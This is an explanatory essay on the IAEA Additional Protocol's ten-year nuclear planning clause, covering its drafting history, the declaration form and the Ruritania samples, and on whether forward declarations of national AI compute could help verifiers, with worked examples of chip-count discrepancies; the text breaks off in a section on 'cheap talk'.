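# Ten-year nuclear plans under the IAEA Additional Protocol and forward declarations of national AI compute

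## What the Additional Protocol asks about the next ten years

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil. It adds reporting duties and access rights for inspectors to the state's existing safeguards agreement. Most of the reports cover things that already exist, such as mines, buildings, research projects and exports, but Article 2.a.(x), the ten-year clause, requires the state to tell the IAEA its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. The fuel cycle runs from uranium mining through enrichment and reactor use to reprocessing and waste.

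Governments now plan AI data centers years ahead too, and a future AI agreement could copy the nuclear clause and require them to declare those plans. Inspectors might learn something new from the declarations, or they might only receive existing national strategies again. How useful the declarations are would depend largely on what the nuclear clause requires, which is less than a quick reading suggests.

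### Safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA's glossary defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies the commitments states have made in their agreements. Every state without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Inspectors use the agreement to verify that none of this material goes into weapons. The work is large and mostly routine. By its own count, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,380 facilities and locations.

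The core of the work is bookkeeping, and the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) sets out the routine. A state reports every change in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month of the change. At intervals, plant operators count and measure the material on site and compare the results with their records. A statistically significant gap may mean loss, theft or diversion, and someone has to explain it. Quantities are recorded in grams and kilograms because small amounts matter. The IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

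All this starts from what the state reports. When governments negotiated the standard agreement around 1970, they assumed that most states could not build a secret fuel cycle separate from the declared one, and that it would be easy to notice anyway. As a result, inspectors routinely visited only agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, a limit that DFAT's *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, links to some governments' fear of industrial espionage. Iraq had such an agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered an extensive covert weapons programme in Iraq, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) recount in a briefing for the US Congress. The first evidence of uranium enrichment came from microscopic particles on the clothing of hostages whom Iraq had held. Major parts of the programme were far from any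 declared site, and other parts were on declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on a routine visit.

A state's accounts could thus be correct and still leave out most of what mattered. Later events in North Korea also suggested this, as the IAEA notes in a booklet on the reforms. In 1993 the IAEA began a review, Programme 93+2, to find ways of checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fitted within existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. On 15 May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text for granting it, the Model Additional Protocol. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, identifies the main change of purpose as the explicit goal of giving assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

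Declarations under the Protocol therefore differ in kind from the accounts. A state describes each building on a nuclear site and what goes on inside it. It also gives the scale of operations at factories that make certain nuclear equipment and the estimated capacity of its uranium mines, for which the Protocol expressly waives detailed material accountancy. The IAEA can't balance these entries as it would accounts, but it can check them for consistency. It compares each declaration with the state's other declarations and with independent information, such as procurement records or environmental samples, and looks for gaps that need explaining. This is the only way to test a plan for the next ten years, because there is nothing yet to count.

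### The wording of the clause

The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text. Article 2.a.(x) requires a state to declare "General plans for the succeeding ten-year period" that bear on how its nuclear fuel cycle will develop, and these include any research and development it plans in that field. The requirement covers these plans only "when approved by the appropriate authorities" in the state.

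Neighbouring items in the article require much more detail than "general plans". For a uranium mine, the state must give the location, operational status and estimated annual capacity. For an export of listed equipment, it must give the identity, quantity and place of intended use. The ten-year clause doesn't list any required details. A government that declared only that it intended to expand nuclear power by the mid-2030s would have provided very little information, but it would be hard to identify any wording in the article that it had violated.

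The ten-year period starts at each declaration, so it moves forward with every annual update. The text does not settle how to treat a project that starts within the period and finishes after it. Since states declare plans rather than completions, starting within the ten years seems enough to require declaration.

The ten-year clause includes planned research because a laboratory can work on enrichment or reprocessing for years before there is a plant to safeguard. Research already under way that involves no nuclear material falls under a separate item, Article 2.a.(i). The Protocol defines relevant research as work on developing processes or systems for the fuel cycle, and it excludes theoretical and basic science.

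The condition about approval has the largest effect on what states declare to the IAEA. The word "when" sets both a condition and a date, so a state need not declare a plan that ministers are still debating but must declare it once the competent office has signed. Much of what officials know about a programme's likely future never becomes part of an approved plan, or does so late. In many countries, the government has already announced the plans it has approved, and critics of the clause begin with this point. If a government hides a programme, the clause makes the concealment a breach of the Protocol but gives the IAEA no separate means of discovering it.

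Nuclear-weapon states can negotiate which measures they adopt from the model text. The British version has been in force since 31 December 2020 and is printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2024). Its ten-year clause, Article 2.a.(ix), adds one word to the model text and covers the development of the "civil" nuclear fuel cycle. Most other items in the protocol apply only where British activities have some link with a non-nuclear-weapon state. The ten-year clause has no such limit, so the United Kingdom declares its civil plans whether or not another country is involved.

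### The form and its deadlines

Negotiators knew that such a short text would leave states unsure what to send, and the Board was assured in May 1997 that guidance would follow quickly. The first guidelines came out that August. The IAEA began revising them in mid-2002, using comments from states and its own staff, and the current version is its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). The guidelines are advice and only the Protocol is binding, but with minor exceptions, every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the guidelines then in force.

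No later edition seems to have replaced the 2004 edition in the twenty-two years since it appeared. The IAEA's online catalogue lists that edition and no successor, and the agency's 2016 guidance for states still refers them to the "AP Guidelines" for help with declarations. The IAEA's *Guidance Documents* page lists newer handbooks, including a 2016 IAEA companion volume on providing information, but these exist alongside the 2004 text. The means of delivery has changed more, since states can now request the software for preparing declarations through an online portal, according to the IAEA's *Forms and Templates* page.

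The guidelines define "appropriate authorities" as the government offices or entities responsible for long-range planning of the fuel cycle. The 2016 guidance adds that this is often a ministry of energy or of natural resources. Private plans also count once such an office has approved them. A utility's proposal for a new reactor therefore stays out of the declaration until the ministry approves it.

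The form is a table under a short header that identifies the state, the safeguards agreement, the article, and the date and period of the declaration. Each row is one plan. The first columns are for an entry number, a reference where the state can point to related entries in its other declarations, and the stage of the fuel cycle, such as reactors or enrichment. The state uses the next column to briefly describe each planned development, with the intended result, any target dates or overall schedule, and the locations involved. Another column is for the same kind of information about planned research, and the state should add an explanation if the research has no connection with its present programme or its planned fuel cycle. The last column is for comments.

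The form therefore includes the locations and dates that are missing from the treaty text. The IAEA also explains how much detail is enough. An entry should let its staff understand how the development fits into the state's declared programme and in what direction that programme might go. Because the standard is usefulness to the reader, an entry's length doesn't determine whether it is adequate, and two sentences could be enough.

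A state sends its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, then an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. A ministry that approves a new reactor programme on 2 January 2026 therefore need not report it under this clause until 15 May 2027, more than sixteen months later. If it approves the programme on 31 December 2026, the gap is four and a half months. States may send corrections or additions sooner. A sixteen-month delay is tolerable for power stations that take a decade to plan and build, but it would be more serious for anything built in two years.

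An update contains only what is new or different. If nothing has changed, the state can return just the header with the entry "No change", and if it has no plans, it enters "Nothing to declare". The IAEA assumes that any earlier entry the update does not mention still holds. This reduces paperwork, but a plan the government has dropped stays on file as current until an official amends it, and the IAEA cannot tell from "No change" alone whether anyone in the ministry checked for changes.

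A state removes a plan from its ten-year declaration in two cases. The first is when the plan becomes an activity that the state must report under another article of the Protocol, such as when research begins or a mine opens. The second is when a planned nuclear facility reaches the stage at which the state must give the IAEA design information, a detailed description of the plant that the IAEA uses to work out how to safeguard it. In both cases the state notes the change in an update and then drops the entry. The IAEA warns that a ten-year plan is no substitute for early design information.

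States now make that second handover earlier than they once did. Before 1992, they had to provide preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, by which time the building was largely finished. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, which the Board approved in 1992, they must provide it as soon as they decide to build or to authorise building, whichever is earlier. They must then submit a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, on the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. For reactors and enrichment plants, then, the ten-year clause adds to these requirements only between the approval of a general plan and the decision to construct. That interval may last many years in a country that debates its nuclear programme openly, but there may be no interval if a government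 moves from private deliberation straight to a construction order.

### Ruritania's two declarations

The guidelines include sample declarations for an invented state, Ruritania. Its first ten-year declaration, as of 1 October 2001, has four entries. One covers uranium and thorium exploration, a new leaching mine and the related research. Another covers laboratory work on enriching uranium with lasers, planned for 2003 to 2006 and dependent on the results of a current project. The other two cover reactors at a new multi-unit power station in the west of the country and a second unit, with 900 megawatts of electrical output, at an existing site called RBA.

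The first annual update is dated 2 May 2002, less than seven months after the original, and describes the position at the end of 2001. Its only entry refers back to the western power station.

| | First declaration | First annual update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Three, about 1,200 MW(e) each | Two, 1,300 MW(e) each |
| Total output | About 3,600 MW(e) | 2,600 MW(e) |
| Type | Light-water, design not yet chosen | Advanced boiling-water |
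| Site | Western part of the country | Calorica, Western Ruritania |
| Timing | Final decision by early 2002 | First unit under construction by February 2005, second a year later |

The place name is the most practical gain for an analyst in Vienna, who can order satellite images of Calorica but not of somewhere as vague as "the western part of Ruritania". The start date is useful in combination with the design-information rules. If construction begins at the end of February 2005, the completed questionnaire is due by about the start of September 2004. An analyst who saw cranes at Calorica in 2003, with no questionnaire on file, would have reason to ask questions at once. An empty site in 2006 would be less concerning, since money and politics often delay nuclear projects.

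Ruritania's planned output has fallen by about 1,000 MW(e), or 28 percent. Both versions of the station use light-water reactors, which run on low-enriched uranium, so the country's future need for enrichment has fallen by roughly the same proportion. The update does not mention the laser enrichment work, however, so the IAEA assumes that it is going ahead as planned. An analyst who had accepted that research as preparation for fuelling a large fleet might now look at it again. There may be a good explanation, but the question arises only when the two entries are read together.

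The second reactor at RBA is missing from the update too. In October 2001 the infrastructure was in place and construction was to begin by the end of 2002. On that schedule, the completed questionnaire would be due in early July 2002, two months after the update, and Ruritania should have sent preliminary information as soon as it decided to build. If the IAEA's design files held nothing on the plant, the agency would want to know whether the project was delayed or the paperwork was late. The Calorica station is also close to the point where design information is due. It has a site, a reactor type and a start date. If those choices amount to a decision to construct, the state already owes design information and the entry should soon be removed from the plan.

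IAEA staff invented a country, Ruritania, to show officials how to complete a form. In the example, Ruritania names places, reports cuts to its plans and chooses a reactor by its own deadline. Real governments may fill in the same columns differently, and most of what they write is confidential.

### Whether a planned site is open to inspectors

The Protocol gives the IAEA a right of complementary access, which lets inspectors visit certain places beyond its routine inspections. The Protocol's articles grant narrower access than DFAT's summary of them suggests. The summary lists the ten-year plans as part of a state's expanded declaration and describes access as covering the locations in that declaration. On that reading, naming Calorica would be enough to let inspectors in.

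Article 5 requires a state to give access to anywhere on an existing nuclear site and to decommissioned facilities. It also covers locations the state has identified under the Article 2 items on mines, source material, exempted material and waste, and, with somewhat weaker obligations, under those on research, equipment manufacture and confirmed imports. It does not cover Article 2.a.(x), the item on ten-year plans, so including a location in a plan does not by itself create a right of access to it. The British protocol renumbers this item and also omits it from the access lists.

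Inspectors have different access to Ruritania's two reactor projects. RBA is already a nuclear site, so they can ask to see any place on it, including the plot for the second unit. Calorica exists only in a plan, so inspectors have no standing right to visit it until the government submits design information. The IAEA can then examine that information and visit during construction to check it.

Article 5.c offers one way around this. The IAEA may specify any location in the country for environmental sampling to resolve a question about the correctness and completeness of the state's declarations, or an inconsistency in them. It must normally give the state a chance to explain first, then at least 24 hours' written notice with reasons. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request at adjacent locations or by other means. Inspectors take samples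 first, and may use visual observation and radiation measurements only if the results don't resolve the question. This procedure suits a warehouse where someone may have secretly handled uranium, but it is nearly useless for checking a plan, because the soil of a future building site looks the same whether or not the state intends to build there.

The IAEA therefore ordinarily follows up on a ten-year plan by letter. Under Article 2.c, it may ask a state to amplify or clarify anything the state has provided under Article 2, including the plans, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. Article 4 provides that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare. The ten-year clause came without inspections of its own, which matters for anyone who wants to apply it to another technology.

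### AI compute and how to measure it

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the data centers that house them. The chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and a large model needs many thousands of them working together. The data centers supply electricity, cooling and network connections.

Companies and governments commonly state the size of a data center in megawatts, meaning the power it can draw. Ruritania's declaration also uses megawatts, but for the power a reactor delivers. At full output, the two reactors at Calorica could supply 26 data centers of 100 megawatts each.

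Megawatts are a convenient but rough measure of AI capacity. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site then has power for 50,000 chips. If the operator later replaces them with chips that do twice the work on the same power, the computing capacity doubles but the megawatts do not change. Plutonium is easier to account for in this respect, because a kilogram of it does not become more potent from year to year. A site's megawatts also set only an upper limit on its computing capacity, since a hall with a full power connection may be half empty.

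Many governments have published some form of national compute plan, which sets out intended data-center capacity, chips or public computing resources over several years. They write these plans for voters, investors and their own ministries. A forward declaration is a formal statement of what a state plans to build or do, made to a verifier, the international or national body that checks whether parties keep an agreement. It could contain the same information as a compute plan, but the state would have a duty to make it, keep it up to date and answer questions about it.

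No known treaty in force requires states to declare their planned or operating AI compute the way the Additional Protocol requires them to declare nuclear plans. Evidence on how such declarations would work has to come from proposals, comparable regimes and the plans that governments have chosen to publish.

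## The case that general plans help verifiers

In May 1996 the IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, gave the Board of Governors a draft of what became the Additional Protocol, in document GOV/2863. An annex explained what the agency hoped to gain from each item a state would have to declare. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reprints the annex in full. The annex's notes on planned activities give the Secretariat's argument for the ten-year clause as it stood before governments began to negotiate the wording.

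### The reasons the IAEA gave

The Secretariat expected plans to help the agency with its own long-term planning and to give more assurance about a state's current activities. If a government has described how it plans to develop its programme, inspectors can judge whether current activities and research are "generally consistent with the declared plans for future development". The IAEA kept both reasons, almost word for word, in its 2004 guidelines.

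An inspectorate has to find money, train people and develop equipment before a new kind of plant opens. Reactors that refuel while running, for example, need different monitoring from those that shut down to refuel. By 2024, 31 states had pledged to triple nuclear energy by 2050. Uncertainty about the type and number of new plants limits the IAEA's ability to plan, according to *Safeguarding a Nuclear Boom* (2025), a report by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The IAEA (2014) had already told its Board that it was safeguarding more facilities in more states without a matching increase in resources. A plan can help the agency prepare even if it is imprecise and nobody verifies it. If a planned reactor is delayed by five years, the agency can still learn from the plan which skills it will need.

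The Secretariat argued for a broader duty than governments accepted. Its draft asked for planned activities that the state owned, funded or authorised, with their locations if known. For research, it also asked for plans that the state had learned of in some other way. States could use their own planning horizon, such as five or ten years, as long as they reported it. The final clause gives analysts a firmer horizon by setting the period at ten years, but it covers only approved plans. That is narrower coverage than the Secretariat wanted, particularly of private research at an early stage.

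### From a mismatch to a question

The assurance comes from consistency checks. Suppose a state declares that over the next ten years it will build two light-water reactors and buy their fuel abroad, and lists no plans for enrichment. An analyst can roughly predict site work, contracts for finished fuel, operator training, and no purchases of enrichment equipment. Then another government tells the IAEA that it refused to sell a company in that state tubes suitable for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA receives around 150 reports of refused nuclear-related purchases a year.

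The refused order proves very little by itself, since tubes of that kind may have other industrial uses. But it doesn't fit a programme without enrichment, and the IAEA can ask the state about it in writing. Officials might reply that a university is studying centrifuges, and would then also have to explain why they left the work out of both the plan and the research declarations. Or they might say that the company makes pumps, which inspectors can check. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the IAEA can ask to visit the workshop and take samples to test for traces of uranium.

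Note K of the 1996 annex describes this procedure in general terms. When something doesn't match, the IAEA consults the state, as it already did over discrepancies in nuclear accounts, and the consultation may settle the matter. The agency must also have a chance to confirm the state's explanation, and the Protocol gives it access to do so. The Secretariat added that its draft did not provide for systematic verification of the declarations, and neither does the final text.

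Supporters of general plans can count that limit as an advantage. Inspectors don't need to check a plan line by line if its main use is to make other things easier to notice. Governments may also be more willing to describe their intentions if postponing a reactor doesn't trigger an inspection. The Secretariat never meant the declarations to be exhaustive. It described them as balancing the benefits of more information against the burden of providing and using it, and it considered states' answers to follow-up questions an essential supplement. On this view, a short plan is adequate because the IAEA can ask for more.

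A plan also commits the government that submits it. A state with a secret enrichment project can leave it out, but then its research, equipment, uranium stocks and imports must all look like those of a country that doesn't enrich. Or it can declare a civil enrichment project as cover, but then it must answer questions about the project and provide design information. Either way, its officials have to keep a false story consistent across several declarations every year, whereas honest officials can copy from their files. The argument is strongest for a large programme with foreign suppliers. A small programme that uses domestic workshops and old uranium stocks may leave analysts with nothing to compare with the plan.

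### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The IAEA has a state evaluation group, a team of specialists led by a country officer, for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The group assesses whether everything the agency knows about the state is consistent. It also draws up the overall approach to safeguards in that state and the annual plan for carrying it out, so a doubt raised during analysis in Vienna can change what inspectors do in the field.

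The group works with three kinds of information. The first comes from the state itself, including nuclear accounts, design information and declarations under the Additional Protocol. The second comes from the IAEA's own work, such as inspections, laboratory samples and camera recordings from nuclear plants. The third comes from satellite images, trade data, scientific journals, company websites and other governments. The IAEA treats tips from third parties with caution because some have proved accurate and others have lacked credibility.

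State reports and the agency's own work supply the great majority of the IAEA's information, and most of what states report is accounting. In 2014 the IAEA put the annual total at about 14,600 accounting reports, with some 700,000 entries, and about 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations on all subjects. The ten-year plans are a small part of those 2,100, so they add little to the paperwork. According to the IAEA, the work of assessing a declaration depends on how accurate and complete it is and how readily the state answers questions, and does not rise in proportion to length. A vague one-line plan could therefore take an analyst longer to assess than a careful one-page plan.

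The IAEA can also check a state's declaration against other states' declarations and other sources. If two countries carry out joint research, it can look for the research in both their declarations. It can compare a state's reported stocks of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because hospital equipment may contain the metal as shielding. Analysts can check a ten-year plan in the same way, and the result may well favour the state. A large excavation on a satellite image could look suspicious, but a declared plan for a reactor at that place and time would explain it before the IAEA wrote to the state to ask. In 1996 the Secretariat expected that more accurate and comprehensive declarations would lead to fewer questions.

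There is some documentary evidence that plans enter the process. In a footnote to its 2014 paper, the IAEA lists them among the information it receives about a state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities. Analysts use such information in acquisition path analysis, a method for identifying the routes by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, explain that analysts identify the capabilities a state already has and estimate how long it would need to complete each step of a route. If a state has the technical capability to build a centrifuge plant, for instance, the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. An approved plan for enrichment research would be directly relevant to the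 time estimate.

The IAEA describes this analysis as technical and free of judgements about whether a state intends to follow any of the routes. A ten-year plan is a statement of intention, but it is useful here as evidence of future capability. When Ruritania declares that a laboratory will test laser enrichment, an analyst can ask what the laboratory will be able to do afterwards without judging the government's motives.

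There appears to be no published case in which a ten-year plan changed such an estimate, prompted a question or led inspectors to visit a site. The IAEA keeps declarations confidential, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way. But without such examples, supporters have to argue from how the system is supposed to work.

States have a reason to answer the IAEA's questions about their plans. Before the IAEA draws its annual conclusion about a state, it must address every anomaly, question and inconsistency it has identified, so a mismatch between a plan and a purchase can hold up the conclusion even if no inspector visits. The most favourable conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, can lead to less frequent and less intensive inspection. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), 136 states had both a comprehensive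 agreement and an additional protocol in force that year, and 74 of them received this conclusion. Cooley and Moran attribute its absence in a number of states to deficiencies in important areas of cooperation, which include the timeliness, correctness and completeness of declarations.

### IAEA tools and AI verification

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec studied which of these nuclear methods could carry over to AI. Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in compute. Krawec then assessed how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon they could.

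The article works through three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of published material on nuclear activities | A public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because independent researchers could build it |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as summaries of compute use | Medium, because developers would have to agree |
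| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data center | Low, because it needs a central body with power to demand the list |

The three cover public information, voluntary disclosures by developers, and equipment already in place, and none is a forward plan. But Krawec also recommends that AI verifiers compare several streams of information, as the IAEA does, and a declared plan would need that comparison to be useful. The low rating for hardware lists is also a reason for caution, because a compulsory compute plan would presumably need the same sort of central body. But a government could reveal much less in a plan than in an inventory of every server.

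The argument for forward declarations of compute extends the nuclear one. The planning benefit applies easily to compute. If a state declares 2 gigawatts of new AI capacity in sites of 100 megawatts each, the verifier knows to expect 20 new data centers and can start hiring and training inspectors. Adapting the consistency check takes more work.

### Half a million unexplained chips

Suppose the state plans to add those 2 gigawatts from 2027 through 2030, and each chip again needs 2 kilowatts, all equipment included. Two gigawatts is 2 million kilowatts, enough to power 1 million chips. If export and customs records show deliveries of 1.5 million chips over the same four years, the planned data centers would lack power for 500,000 of them. Running those chips would take another gigawatt.

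If the plan includes a schedule, the verifier can ask about this much sooner. If capacity and deliveries were spread evenly, the new data centers would take 250,000 chips a year while 375,000 arrived. After the first year the excess would be 125,000 chips, which would need 250 megawatts, and the verifier could ask about it three years before the programme was due to finish.

The verifier would first have to check its own calculation, because the result depends heavily on the assumed power per chip, which varies between models and generations. If each chip drew 1.33 kilowatts, the 2 gigawatts would supply all 1.5 million chips and there would be no discrepancy. At 2.5 kilowatts, it would supply only 800,000, and the number unexplained would rise to 700,000. So before writing to the state, the verifier needs to know which chip models arrived as well as how many chips.

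If the gap survives that check, there are still many innocent explanations. The state might give this account of the 500,000:

| The state's explanation | Chips | What the verifier could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced older chips in existing data centers | 200,000 | Disposal or resale records for the old chips |
| They are in storage until new buildings are ready | 150,000 | A warehouse visit and the construction schedule |
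| Companies sold them on to buyers abroad | 90,000 | Import records from the receiving countries |
| Operators hold them as spares | 30,000 | Maintenance records and a count of stock |

Together these account for 470,000 chips. The remaining 30,000 would fill a 60-megawatt data center. The gap might come from double counting or late paperwork, or the chips might be in a facility that the state has not declared. The plan doesn't show which, but it has helped narrow the question from 1.5 million chips to 30,000, and investigators can check each explanation separately. An honest state also gets a chance to clear itself without opening every data center to inspection.

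Another innocent explanation, which could cause more trouble for the method, is that a company built data centers that no national planning office approved. Under wording like that of the nuclear clause, the government would have no duty to include them in its plan. Private nuclear plants need government licences, so the approval condition excludes few that are close to construction, but a private data center may need only a building permit and a power connection. If the declaration covered only public projects, large mismatches would be routine, and the verifier would spend most of its time asking about ordinary business.

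An AI agreement would also need its own rules for what happens when a state gives an unsatisfactory answer. The IAEA can seek access under the Protocol and withhold a favourable conclusion while questions remain open. A compute verifier with neither power could calculate that 30,000 chips were missing but would have no way to act on that finding.

A general plan probably rules out less for AI than for nuclear energy. The fuel cycle has distinct stages, so a government that declares reactors but no enrichment tells inspectors something definite without giving any numbers. AI compute has no equally clear division, because operators can use many of the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. If the invented state had declared only that it would "expand national AI capacity" by 2030, 1 million, 1.5 million or 3 million chips would all have been consistent with its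 plan. The verifier could question the state only because it had declared 2 gigawatts and a date.

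## The case that general plans are strategy documents

The ten-year clause would not have required that state to give a figure of 2 gigawatts or a date. A sentence about expanding capacity would have been enough, and many governments have already published one in a strategy. A sceptic can therefore argue that a duty to declare general plans gives the verifier only what is already in the published strategy. The drafting history supports this view, because the IAEA first asked for much more than it got.

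### From Draft 1 to the final clause

The IAEA's Secretariat wrote three drafts of the Protocol before governments negotiated the text. The third was part of GOV/2863, the May 1996 document that also gave the reasons for the clause. In June the Board created Committee 24 to negotiate from that draft. The committee met four times between July 1996 and April 1997, and delegates from 61 states attended each of the first three sessions, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

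Rosenthal and colleagues reprint the successive wordings of the article on plans:

| Text | Whose plans | Period | Planned locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, November 1995 | Any plans for the national fuel cycle | None stated | When known |
| Draft 2, February 1996 | Activities the state owned, funded or authorised, or knew of in another way | None stated | When known |
| Draft 3, May 1996 | Activities the state owned, funded or authorised | None stated | When known |
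| Final text, April 1997 | General plans that the appropriate authorities have approved | Next ten years | Not mentioned |

In Draft 1 the words "when known" qualified only the locations, so a state would have had to declare every plan for its fuel cycle to the IAEA, including plans that private companies had never told the government about. Draft 2 was more realistic, since it covered a company's plan for an enrichment laboratory if the state had heard of it. Draft 3 dropped the phrase covering plans the state had only heard about, which excluded purely private plans, and no later draft restored them. The Secretariat was not quite consistent, since the explanatory annex in the same document as Draft 3 still covered research plans "otherwise coming to the knowledge of" the state.

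The other limits came from Committee 24. The terms "general", "ten-year" and "when approved" were all absent from Draft 3 but appeared in the text that the committee agreed in April 1997. Planned locations also dropped out of the text in those months. The ten-year period had been only an example in GOV/2863 but became the rule. Its request that states disclose any other limits on their information never entered the article.

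Of these changes, the approval condition probably weakened the duty most. Suppose a ministry has started paying for a planned enrichment laboratory, but the government has no overall plan for enrichment. Under Draft 3, that funding would have required the state to describe the laboratory and give its site, if known. Under the final text, the state can wait until the responsible office approves a general plan that includes the laboratory. The final text also allows six more weeks for annual updates, which Draft 3 required by 31 March.

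The clause lost no right to visit planned sites, because the Secretariat never asked for one. Draft 3 gave inspectors access to places including mines, research laboratories and equipment factories, but its access list already left out the article on plans.

Governments also trimmed much of the rest of the Protocol. Draft 3 asked equipment factories for their annual production and capacity, but the final text asks for the "scale of operations". The IAEA had proposed to verify imports and exports of equipment, but it got reports of exports and no systematic verification. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that those who wanted to spare industry and those who wanted to strengthen the IAEA could agree only by reducing the Protocol's impact and cost. The thin clause on plans may therefore reflect a general dislike of paperwork more than a judgement that plans are useless.

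Laura Rockwood, the IAEA lawyer who was the Protocol's primary author, remembered the negotiation as less damaging. In *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), from PNNL, a US national laboratory, she said that the agreed document "looked remarkably like" the one she and a colleague had first formulated. That may well be true of the Protocol as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the table for the article on plans.

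### Germany and Brazil propose deletion

After the July 1996 session, Germany proposed in writing that the committee delete the article. Brazil proposed the same in October. The Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic urged the committee to keep it.

Rosenthal and colleagues record these positions without giving a reason for any of them. Their history received funding from the US Department of Energy, but it draws on the meeting records and reports the arguments of many delegations. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on a legal blog, praises it for describing what the parties said and did, although the post's author had read only part of it. The history may therefore omit reasons because delegates gave few.

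They said much more about the neighbouring article on current research. In December 1995 the German delegation told the Board that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" did much of the country's nuclear work without government planning or finance, and that most of them needed no licence or registration for it. Japan added in June 1996 that states could not usually obtain such information from private companies or guarantee that it was correct. Both points would apply equally to private plans, but it would be a guess to say that they explain why Germany wanted to delete the article on plans.

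A legal problem lay behind them. Germany and Belgium wanted to make the reporting duties subject to national law, and the Secretariat replied that states could then neutralise the Protocol by legislation. Rosenthal and colleagues write that either the Protocol would lose much of its power or states would have to pass laws giving themselves far more control over private business. They add that the worry was mainly about private research, which came up in only two items of Article 2.a, those on research and on plans.

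The committee reached a compromise on private research already under way. Article 2.b.(i) obliges a state to make "every reasonable effort" to describe private work on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes, and the chairman insisted that this meant a very serious effort. The committee made no similar provision for private plans. A company's enrichment research therefore becomes reportable when it starts, but before then the state has to declare the plan only if the responsible office has approved it.

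An AI agreement would face the same difficulty sooner, because private companies plan many of the largest data centers. Its negotiators could copy the "reasonable effort" duty and, unlike Committee 24, extend it to plans.

A state that dislikes a reporting duty can also decline to adopt a protocol. By March 2009 Germany had adopted one, but Brazil was among only six NPT states without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and had not adopted a protocol. There is no sign that the article on plans influenced Brazil's decision, but the IAEA learns from declarations only about governments that have agreed to make them. Iran, also among the six, had applied its protocol provisionally for a time but stopped in early 2006.

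### An honest state and a copy

Suppose two states each declare that they will build two light-water reactors by 2036, buy the fuel abroad and do no enrichment. The first state means it, but the second state's army is building centrifuges in a tunnel. The second government can copy the first one's declaration, so an analyst who has only the two documents cannot tell which state is building the centrifuges.

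An analyst might start by thinking that 2 percent of states like these have a secret programme. If 90 percent of honest states and 80 percent of dishonest ones would submit such a plan, reading it lowers the estimate to about 1.8 percent. If both groups are equally likely to submit it, the estimate doesn't change.

Later events may not show which state was honest either. Suppose that in 2030 inspectors learn of preparations for enrichment in the first, honest state. Its officials explain that the cabinet changed its mind in January and that the next update isn't due until May 2031. Changing a plan isn't a breach, so this explanation is sufficient. The second state can give the same explanation when someone finds its tunnel. To show that the second state's declaration was false when it was made, the IAEA would need to know what the responsible office had approved and when. That evidence is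 usually in the government's own files, and the government also decides which office is responsible.

The second state would still have broken other rules. It owed the IAEA design information when it decided to build, and it must account for any uranium it enriches. But a sceptic can reply that those duties would exist without the ten-year clause.

The best-known discoveries of secret nuclear work also did not depend on statements about the future. Particles on hostages' clothing gave the first evidence of enrichment in Iraq. In North Korea, as Rockwood recalled, a swipe sample from a complex for handling highly radioactive material showed that the state had probably not declared all its nuclear material. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's programme, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), an article on how far the agency could serve as a model. These cases are only weak evidence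 against the clause, because none of the three states was applying an additional protocol when its secret work came to light, so the IAEA had no ten-year plan to compare with what it found.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort to send, do not bind the sender, and make claims that the receiver cannot check. A ten-year plan comes close to this, because an official can write one in an afternoon, the government can change it at will, and inspectors cannot check whether the government intends to follow it.

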